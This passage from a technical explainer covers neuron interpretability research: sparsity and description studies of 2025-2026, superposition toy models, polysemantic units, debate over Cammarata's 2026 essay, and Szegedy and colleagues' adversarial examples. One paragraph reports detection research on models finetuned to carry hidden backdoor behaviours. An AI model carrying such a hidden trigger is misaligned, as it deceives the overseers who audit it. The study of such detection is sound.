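Interest in single neurons revived in 2025 and 2026. Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons that were about as small as circuits of SAE features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata had worked on the 2023 OpenAI study and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published a companion paper with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

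This open model is a mixture of experts. It splits each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of them. The model has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

Unlike the ReLU units described so far, each of its neurons computes two numbers from its input, passes one of them (the gate) through the SiLU function, and multiplies the result by the other number. For example, SiLU turns a gate of 2 into about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 if the other number is 3 and about −5.3 if it is −3. A neuron can therefore have large positive or large negative activations, and the two can mean different things. Tigges and colleagues counted an activation as high if it was above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

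They gave three reasons neurons might be hopeless as units of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of neurons or directions in activation space could be interpreted. A neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

To test the first possibility, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would give the correct next token a probability about 6% lower on average. That is a small change given that more than nine tenths of the activations were switched off, though some particular skill might have suffered more.

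A random rotation would make a good comparison. Randomly rotating a large layer's activation vector gives coordinates that follow a bell curve, whatever the original activations looked like. Switching off all but the largest 7.8% of these coordinates would remove about 62% of the total squared activation. This would probably raise the loss by more than 2.9%, but the increase could be smaller than expected, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

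To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output on different inputs. They grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of the neuron's effect. The others had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

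This way of counting is more lenient than the older one, which depended on whether the texts that excite a neuron have a common subject. Two unrelated subjects can belong to one mode if the same neurons are involved in both. Tigges and colleagues chose this method because people can disagree about what counts as one concept, and inputs that look unrelated may have something in common that the circuit reveals. However, a neuron with one mode might still need a long description, and the number of modes depends on how different two circuits must be to count as separate.

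For the third possibility, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge that read the description was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random text. This is the easier kind of comparison in the violin example, so the result shows that the descriptions had the right general subject but not that they were narrow enough.

Their more demanding simulation test used the description to predict a neuron's high activations token by token, and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predicted activations could undo. They undid 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this is restorable, the predicted activations would lower the loss by 0.0058, or 58% of the full damage. This test goes further than the correlation score used in 2023 because it weights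 each mistake by the harm it does to the model's predictions.

The descriptions also made it possible to write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that matched the top passages by coincidence would seldom help anyone do this. But a description that did help could still be incomplete. For the neuron that fires on both violins and tax forms, the description "violins" is enough to write a passage that excites it strongly, even though it omits tax forms.

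All these results are better for strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Templeton and colleagues had also found that SAE features became less specific as they became less active. This partly answers the old complaint that top examples describe only the top of a neuron's range, which matters less if strong activations account for most of the neuron's effect on the model's output. Gale and colleagues had found that an AlexNet unit whose top 60 examples were very clear was almost useless as a detector at lower activations, but they didn't measure how much those lower activations affected the network's answers.

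Tigges and colleagues also ran random-direction baselines in their work on what neurons compute. These are the closest modern repeat of the comparison Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013. The main figures can't count against the 2013 claim without such a baseline, because a random direction might also do well against random text, as the BERT study and the SAEs with random encoders suggest. The 95% accuracy shows that people can describe neurons usefully, but not that neurons are special compared with random directions.

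### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning they use all their MLP neurons on every token. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to remove, and measured how many of its strongest neurons each model had to keep.

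In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token went up:

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
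| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't contradict the results on Qwen3.6, but they make those results less encouraging. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person who wanted a nearly complete account of how the largest Gemma model chose a single token would have to combine 286,000 descriptions. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found are far smaller, at about 200 neurons, because they only have to explain the choice between two forms of a verb. Keeping the whole loss within 2.9% also requires preserving everything else that affects the model's predictions.

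The counts are also likely to be too high, because both studies rank neurons by the strength of their activation rather than by their effect. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.5 to the residual stream. One with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 2 adds four times as much, but ranks lower. Ranking neurons by effect would lower the counts, though it might not change the trend. The fixed percentage is also a stricter limit for larger models, because their loss is lower to begin with. It allows a rise of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This probably explains some of the twentyfold increase in Gemma 3, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

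The study also found that the 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. If the shared expert's neurons are counted too, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is about one and a half times 7.8%, but still well below the share in the largest Gemma 3 model.

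Expert neurons can also look more selective than they are on their own. Suppose a neuron would respond to any noun, but the router sends its expert only words to do with music. Its strongest activations would fall on "violin", "piano" and "drum", and it would look like a detector for musical instruments. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not carry over. Even where it does, "musical instruments" accurately describes what the neuron responds to in the running model. The description would be wrong only if someone used it to credit the neuron alone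 with a distinction that the router had already made.

### Unfamiliar text

The passages used to write and test a description may not resemble those where it matters most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, argues that researchers want to understand models mainly to foresee problems in new situations. A description that works on familiar text doesn't show that they can. The post proposes that an explanation should tell you more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. Learning that a violin neuron fired on a prompt about violins, for example, adds nothing.

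The post lists five kinds of text on which it would like to see the methods tested:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated process;
- random words strung together;
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and the documents with which developers shape a model's character;
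- malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards.

The post calls for tests but reports none, so it doesn't show that descriptions fail on such text. The worry has a good precedent, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a BERT neuron's apparent meaning could change from one collection of text to another. A corpus of 10 billion tokens is much more varied than any of theirs, but some of the texts on the list are rare almost by definition.

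Work on safety gives a partial answer. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that researchers had finetuned to have hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular input. They compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This comes closer to the standard the post proposes, because reading an ordinary prompt would not reveal a backdoor, but it doesn't cover gibberish or patterns learned on the spot.

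### Neurons in a newer vision model

Some recent evidence favours learned features over neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 learned features in DINOv3, a recent image model. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE. For each unit, the researchers used a diffusion model to generate four images, steering it towards pictures that excite the unit but stay close to natural photographs. GPT-5.4 then named what the four images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (nothing visible) to 4 (very clear). The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90. 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features were rated above 2.5, which counted as a success.

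The gap is large for samples of 100, but the test is a small pilot with one AI rater, and it may have favoured the features. The paper describes the 100 random features in its main study as "high-activation" and reports the same average GPT-5.4 rating for them as in the pilot, so the pilot probably used the same features. If the neurons came from the whole layer, the two samples were chosen differently. The images are also synthetic, and participants in the earlier experiments on image units learned less from synthetic images than from photographs.

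Four images that strongly excite a unit, like a row of its top examples, show only part of what the unit does. For one learned feature, the paper generated images at increasing levels of activation. The weaker ones showed green surfaces and painted lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball, while the strongest always contained a tennis ball. A rater who saw only the strongest images would have described the feature as a ball detector and given it a high score.

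## Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to describe because they respond to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. It responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), an article on studying image classifiers unit by unit. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* use it to introduce the idea to newcomers.

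A unit that responds to two things may detect something they share, as a wheel detector would respond to both cars and bicycles. *Zoom In* argued against this explanation with feature visualization, which starts with an image of noise and adjusts its pixels until the unit responds strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shape common to all three. The usual conclusion, as AISafety.info puts it, was that the unit just happened to get unrelated features attached to it.

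*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog units in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as a form of storage, since later units could recover the car from the combination. Suppose, for example, that unit A responds to dogs facing left, unit B responds to dogs facing right, and both respond to cars. A later unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) then gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. Another that computes ReLU(A − B) gives 1 only for the dog facing left. Two units can therefore represent three things, as long as two dogs facing opposite ways never appear together, because ReLU(A + B − 1) would also give 1 for them.

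### A network with too few units

This kind of sharing is superposition, and in a real network it is hard to prove, because nobody has a list of the network's true features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number m of hidden units and then rebuild it:

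h = Wx,

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. To reconstruct the feature as x′ᵢ, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance assigned to feature i.

In the smallest case, the network has one hidden unit for two equally important features. It could use W = (1, 0), which keeps the first feature and drops the second. It could also use W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two readings before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so both readings are exactly right. If both features are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the readings after the ReLU are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

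The better arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the unit, with b = 0, gives p²/3, since errors arise only when both features are present. If both are always present, the error is 0.083 for dropping one and 0.333 for sharing. If each is present 10% of the time, the error is 0.031 for dropping one and 0.003 for sharing. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

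Without the ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain, and this form of sharing would produce twice as much error as dropping a feature, however rare the features were. More generally, Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. It represents only the m most important ones.

In networks trained on the two-feature case with varying sparsity and importance, the best weights switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other, as the calculations predicted. Sparsity had the same effect in a network with 20 features and five hidden units. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. It first paired features in opposite directions, as in W = (1, −1), and later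 used other shapes.

### Five features in two dimensions

One of these shapes is a pentagon. Five features share two hidden units, each in a direction 72 degrees from the next. If every direction has length 1, the dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.809. When feature 1 is fully active and the rest are absent, its neighbours, 2 and 5, each get a false reading of 0.309. The ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two, but removing the 0.309 requires a bias of −0.309.

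| Features present, at strength 1 | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | Readings after a bias of −0.309 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5, 0.191 | 0.309, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network identifies it correctly but gives too low a reading. When features 2 and 5 are both present, it misreads features 1, 2 and 5. The false signals from 2 and 5, the neighbours of feature 1, add up to 0.618, so feature 1 still reads 0.309 after the bias is applied, although it is absent. Features 2 and 5 partly cancel each other, and their readings fall to zero.

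The network can correct the low reading of 0.691 by making its directions longer. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at full strength reads 1 and its neighbours read 0. But a feature at 0.5 would then read only 0.28, and one below 0.31 would read 0. Elhage and colleagues found that the pentagons in trained networks lie off the unit circle for this reason, with only a slight negative bias.

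In their pentagon experiment, each of the five features was present in 5% of inputs, so two or more occurred together in only about 2.3% of inputs. Confusions like the one in the table therefore add little to the average error. When they made one feature more common, the other directions moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the rare feature was left out.

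Elhage and colleagues also measured the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of every direction's squared overlap with it, including its own. For the pentagon, this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, so five features fill exactly two dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the fractions clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. They suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" of real networks.

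### Where real networks might use superposition

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. The researchers chose the features and can see where the network put them, so they can observe superposition directly instead of inferring it. But they built in the conditions that favour it. The features are separate, each is usually absent, and there are more of them than hidden units. In the main experiments they are also independent of one another. The network only has to copy its input, while real networks have to compute new things from theirs. Elhage and colleagues did show that a small network can calculate absolute values while its features are in superposition, but they considered it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

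The hidden layer also has no privileged basis, because the network applies no nonlinear function to h. In the pentagon, the first hidden unit has weights of 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309 on the five features, so it responds to all of them. Turning the whole pentagon by 30 degrees changes these weights but leaves every output the same. The units are therefore as arbitrary as Szegedy and colleagues thought AlexNet's were, and the layer resembles a language model's residual stream more than the neurons of an MLP.

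In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model working near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. If superposition were everywhere, the features would interfere too much, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons per coordinate. Linsefors also cites the finding that VPD, a method for splitting a model into components, finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. This is weaker support, because a decomposition method can miss components.

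Superposition would also make a network's weights misleading. In the pentagon, tracing the path from input to output would show feature 1 exciting features 2 and 5 with a strength of 0.309, although nothing in the data connects them. The apparent link comes only from the angle between their directions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave one particular answer. Similarly, strong connections from a car feature to dog units don't by themselves show that the network uses those connections for anything.

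A unit can also become polysemantic even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) attributes some mixing to accidents of training. A network starts with random weights, so two unrelated features may happen to connect most strongly to the same unit. Training can then strengthen both connections instead of moving one feature to another unit. For example, if each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 units at random, about five pairs of features would share a unit, even though at least 900 units would stay empty. Unlike superposition, this sharing doesn't help the network represent anything it couldn't otherwise.

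### Units that grow into related territory

Six years after *Zoom In*, Cammarata concluded that its two famous examples were mistakes. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. On this view, the model's later layers were hard to read partly because of flaws in its architecture, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization," in which a unit starts by responding to one thing and gradually extends to related things.

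One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Each step makes sense, since "diy" contains the letters and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". But someone who examined the neuron only after training might see it respond to "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" and conclude that it combined two unrelated things.

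雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a longer chain. A unit that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. One can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, so a plausible chain reconstructed afterwards is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Watching a unit take these steps during training, as Cammarata reports doing, is much better evidence. Predicting from an early version of a unit what it will respond to next would be better still.

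Under a newer interpretation, the cat and car unit detects a V shape. According to 雷峰网, it also responds to foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the spray from fireboats, while round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it. On this account, the whiskers in the old visualizations were a side effect of the method. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so a program that adjusts pixels to excite a unit tends to produce animal features even if a pointed outline would be enough. Cammarata's group constrained the program to match more closely how real photographs excite the unit, and also examined what suppressed it.

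The flames and fireboats are good evidence that the unit detects V shapes, because someone who thought it detected cats and cars would not expect them. A V shape is a less obvious explanation for the cat legs. One could test the idea directly with plain V-shaped outlines and with cat faces edited to be round. A V detector should respond to the outlines but not to the round faces, even with their eyes and whiskers intact.

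A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a related hypothetical example, in which a researcher who knows little thermodynamics finds a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher, who doesn't recognise the concept, calls it polysemantic. If Cammarata is right, researchers overlooked a V shape for years, even though it is a much simpler concept than entropy.

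雷峰网 reports that the "dog" units in the car circuit detect symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera, and that the old method showed dogs because the training photographs contain so many of them. A car seen from the front would activate such units, and later layers could use the information for both cars and dogs. Cammarata also found no later unit that uses the supposed hidden combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. This removes the best-known example of superposition in an image classifier, but it doesn't rule out others.

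### The evidence in the essay

Units might mix unrelated things because a layer has too few of them. Cammarata's strongest evidence against this explanation comes from an improved InceptionV1. In the original, almost no unit in the last layer was easy to interpret. After architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of the layer's units were. If a shortage of units were the only cause, the mixing should have remained. However, the new architecture may use its units more efficiently, and whether a layer has too few units also depends on how much it has to represent.

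The figure also depends on what counts as easy to interpret. It fits earlier signs that training details affect how well units match concepts, though the change Bau and colleagues tested, batch normalisation, made the match worse.

Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had coarser units, such as a single car unit where a larger network has several for different kinds of car. 雷峰网 reports that in a more extreme test, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were readable, even though superposition might have been expected to fill them with unrelated things because the information could not bypass this layer. One of the units had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles.

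This supports the idea that networks merge related things when they run short of units, but it isn't a fair test of superposition. A unit that merges curves at ten angles loses the angle but still detects the curve. The features in the main toy-model experiments were independent, so merging two of them would have no such benefit. Edges and curves are also common in photographs, whereas features in the toy model share dimensions only when they are rare. Shrinking a later layer, where units respond to rarer things such as particular animals and vehicles, would be a fairer test.

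For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

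These numbers are easy to misread. Even a neuron with two clean poles may need a description for each. The share also depends on the cutoff for weak activations, which tend to add related subjects. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people close to him. Errors in interpretation can also make a neuron's responses seem unrelated. This happened with a neuron for the *Titanic* because the tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata included a rough figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and warns against treating it as precise.

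Earlier studies reported much lower figures. In 2023 the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14. But the models, the tools and the standard all changed between those studies and the essay. OpenAI scored predictions of activations in GPT-2 XL, while the essay's 90% figure counts main jobs in a much larger and more recent model. The difference between 1.7% and 90% therefore can't show how much cleaner neurons have become, or how much of the old difficulty came from the tools.

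### Replies to the essay

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports three sceptical responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

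Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. One can know what excites a neuron without knowing how it combines with thousands of others to produce an answer. Working out how neurons combine looks harder given inneratom-ai's finding that larger models need more neurons for each token. Potts's objection applies less to the November companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, which tested descriptions of neurons by experiment.

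According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded part of the criticism, saying that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point matters because Szegedy and colleagues proposed in 2013 that meaning lies in combinations of units. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for laboratories' unpublished models, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

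The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI also discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks.

### An observation that would separate the accounts

Finding a later unit that recovers cars from several mixed units doesn't settle which account is right, because the formula ReLU(A + B − 1) from the dog example would look the same under either. If A detects things that face the camera and B detects things with headlights, the later unit finds the fronts of cars by combining two meaningful clues. If A and B are arbitrary mixtures that both happen to include cars, the later unit finds cars by undoing superposition. To tell these cases apart, we have to check whether the things that excite A are related to each other.

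Retraining the same network from many random starting points would test whether superposition or generalization explains most polysemantic units. In the toy model, five equally common and important features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 equally good orders, so which features are neighbours varies between runs. If superposition is the main explanation, the things that share a unit should also vary between runs. If units instead come to respond to more things by generalization, related things should share a unit repeatedly, because the links between them are in the training data each time.

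The comparison needs to control for how often the paired things occur together. Superposition causes the least interference when the things that share a unit rarely occur together, so some unrelated pairs could recur for that reason alone. Researchers would have to compare related pairs with unrelated pairs that occur together just as rarely, and the raters judging which pairs are related shouldn't know which ones shared a unit. If related pairs share units much more often, that would favour Cammarata's account. If both kinds share units equally often, superposition or accident would be the better explanation. Adding spare units would help to tell those two apart, because superposition should largely disappear when there is room for every feature, while accidental sharing should only become less common.

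Dravid and colleagues' study of Rosetta neurons, which recur in separately trained models, provides some indirect evidence against the idea that nearly all neurons are clean. In larger models, the other neurons made up a larger share of the total but were no more selective. However, the study judged vision neurons by the images that activated them most, and a unit that detects V shapes in cats, cars and flames could easily look unselective by that measure.

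## Small input changes that alter the output

The 2013 claim about stability can be tested with only an image, the network's answer, and a way to search for nearby images that get a different answer, because the claim doesn't depend on what any hidden unit means.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues started with an image x, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. They looked for the change r that solves this problem:

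minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the geometric length of the change. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still a valid image.

This is hard to solve directly because a label changes all at once. A small adjustment to r usually leaves the label as it was, which gives no hint about where to look next. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with the network's loss for l, a number that falls smoothly as the network gives l a higher probability. For a fixed constant c, they minimised

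c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Like training, this method follows the slope of the loss, but it changes the image's pixels instead of the network's weights.

The constant c sets the penalty for changing the image. Suppose an image has a single pixel with value x = 0.4, and after the pixel is changed by r, the network gives label l a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−20(x + r − 0.5))). The label switches to l when the pixel reaches 0.5, so the smallest sufficient change is 0.1. If the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, the best r is 0.21 for c = 2 and about 0.15 for c = 5, both larger than necessary. For c = 12 it is 0.08, which is too small to change the label. A line search, which tries different values of c, finds a c just below 10 that gives an r just above 0.1. The paper describes searching for the smallest c that works, but this is probably a mistake, since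 the largest c that works gives the smallest change.

The procedure finds the smallest change that alters the output if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex, so the procedure may find a change larger than necessary. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits, and closer adversarial examples may exist.

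### Photographs and digits

For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, a typical change of about 1.7 steps per pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs printed in the paper as ostriches, so the search could steer different images to the same chosen label. The search also worked on a network with about a billion weights, trained without labels on 10 million YouTube images. Szegedy and colleagues trained a car detector on this network's last layer, then altered pictures of cars so that the detector missed them.

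On MNIST digits, the researchers altered every image until the network got it wrong, so accuracy fell to 0% by construction and the informative result is how small the changes were. For two networks, each with two hidden layers, the average distortions were 0.058 and 0.065. These are about ten times AlexNet's figure, so "imperceptible" describes the changes to the photographs better than those to the digits. In geometric length, however, the changes to the photographs were greater, at about 2.5 compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for the digits, because a photograph has far more pixel values.

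Random noise had to be much larger to do similar damage. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Random noise is less effective because it is spread over many directions. On a 784-pixel digit, noise of standard deviation 0.06 has a total length of about 1.7 but typically moves the image by only 0.06 along any particular direction. An adversarial change of the same length goes entirely in a direction that raises the wrong label's score.

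Even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, could be fooled by a distortion of only 0.062, about the same as for the deeper networks. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made linear classifiers harder to fool but much less accurate. The strongest penalty raised the required distortion to 0.14 and the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

### The same images fool other networks

To test whether an adversarial example exploits a quirk of one network, Szegedy and colleagues gave the altered digits to networks they had not used to make them.

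Some of the resulting error rates are misleading because the linear classifiers made many mistakes even on unaltered images. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool a network with hidden layers of 100 units, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so the 21.1% rate is no evidence of transfer.

The networks with two hidden layers give a clearer result because they made no errors on the original training images. The network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered for the network with layers of 200 units. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the digits altered for the smaller one. Neither network misclassified digits with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, although this noise changed the images more than either set of alterations did.

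These networks had all learned from the same images. For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. In the table, A stands for a design with two hidden layers of 100 units, and B for one with layers of 123 and 456 units. The number gives the half of the data that the network learned from. They made adversarial versions of the test images for each network and measured how often all three got them wrong:

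| Change to the test images | Errors by A1 | Errors by B1 | Errors by A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A1, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B1, distortion 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for A2, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A1, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B1, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
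| Made for A2, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A2 misclassified only 5.9% of the images made for A1 at their original size. This is a small effect, since A2 also misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Nearly all the transfer rates in the paper are multiples of 1/256, which suggests they come from 256 images. If so, 5.9% is 15 images, compared with about 6 for noise.

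The effect is much larger when the changes are enlarged to a distortion of 0.1. Images made for A1 then fooled A2 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. Size matters so much because the search stops as soon as A1's label changes. If a change of length 1.7 is enough to alter A1's label, but A2's label changes only at 2.5 in the same direction, the original change fools only A1. Enlarging it to 2.8 (a distortion of 0.1) fools both.

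The printed formula for the enlargement doesn't do this as it stands. It replaces the altered image x′ with

x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂.

If ‖ ‖₂ has its standard meaning, the new change has a length of 0.1 and a distortion of 0.1/28, or about 0.0036, so the formula would make the change much smaller. The formula gives a distortion of 0.1 only if the norm means the root-mean-square change per pixel. The text also calls the step from 0.06 to 0.1 a 40% increase, but it is about 67%.

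Sharing training data seems to have mattered more than sharing a design. The images made for A1, with enlarged distortions, fooled B1, which had the same data but a different design, 98% of the time. They fooled A2, which had the same design but different data, only 43% of the time. The comparison covers only three networks, though. Both halves of the training data also came from the same collection of digits, so the result doesn't show that the images would fool a network trained on a different kind of picture.

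Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to particular training images. They couldn't explain the transfer, and acknowledged that their bounds on the steepness of each layer didn't explain it either. One recently proposed explanation involves superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found that transfer between small artificial networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

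### Training on altered images

A network can be trained on the altered images it gets wrong, using the correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a network of two hidden layers of 100 units each. They kept a pool of these adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones made for the current network, and mixed the pool into the training data. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for a network of this size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout.

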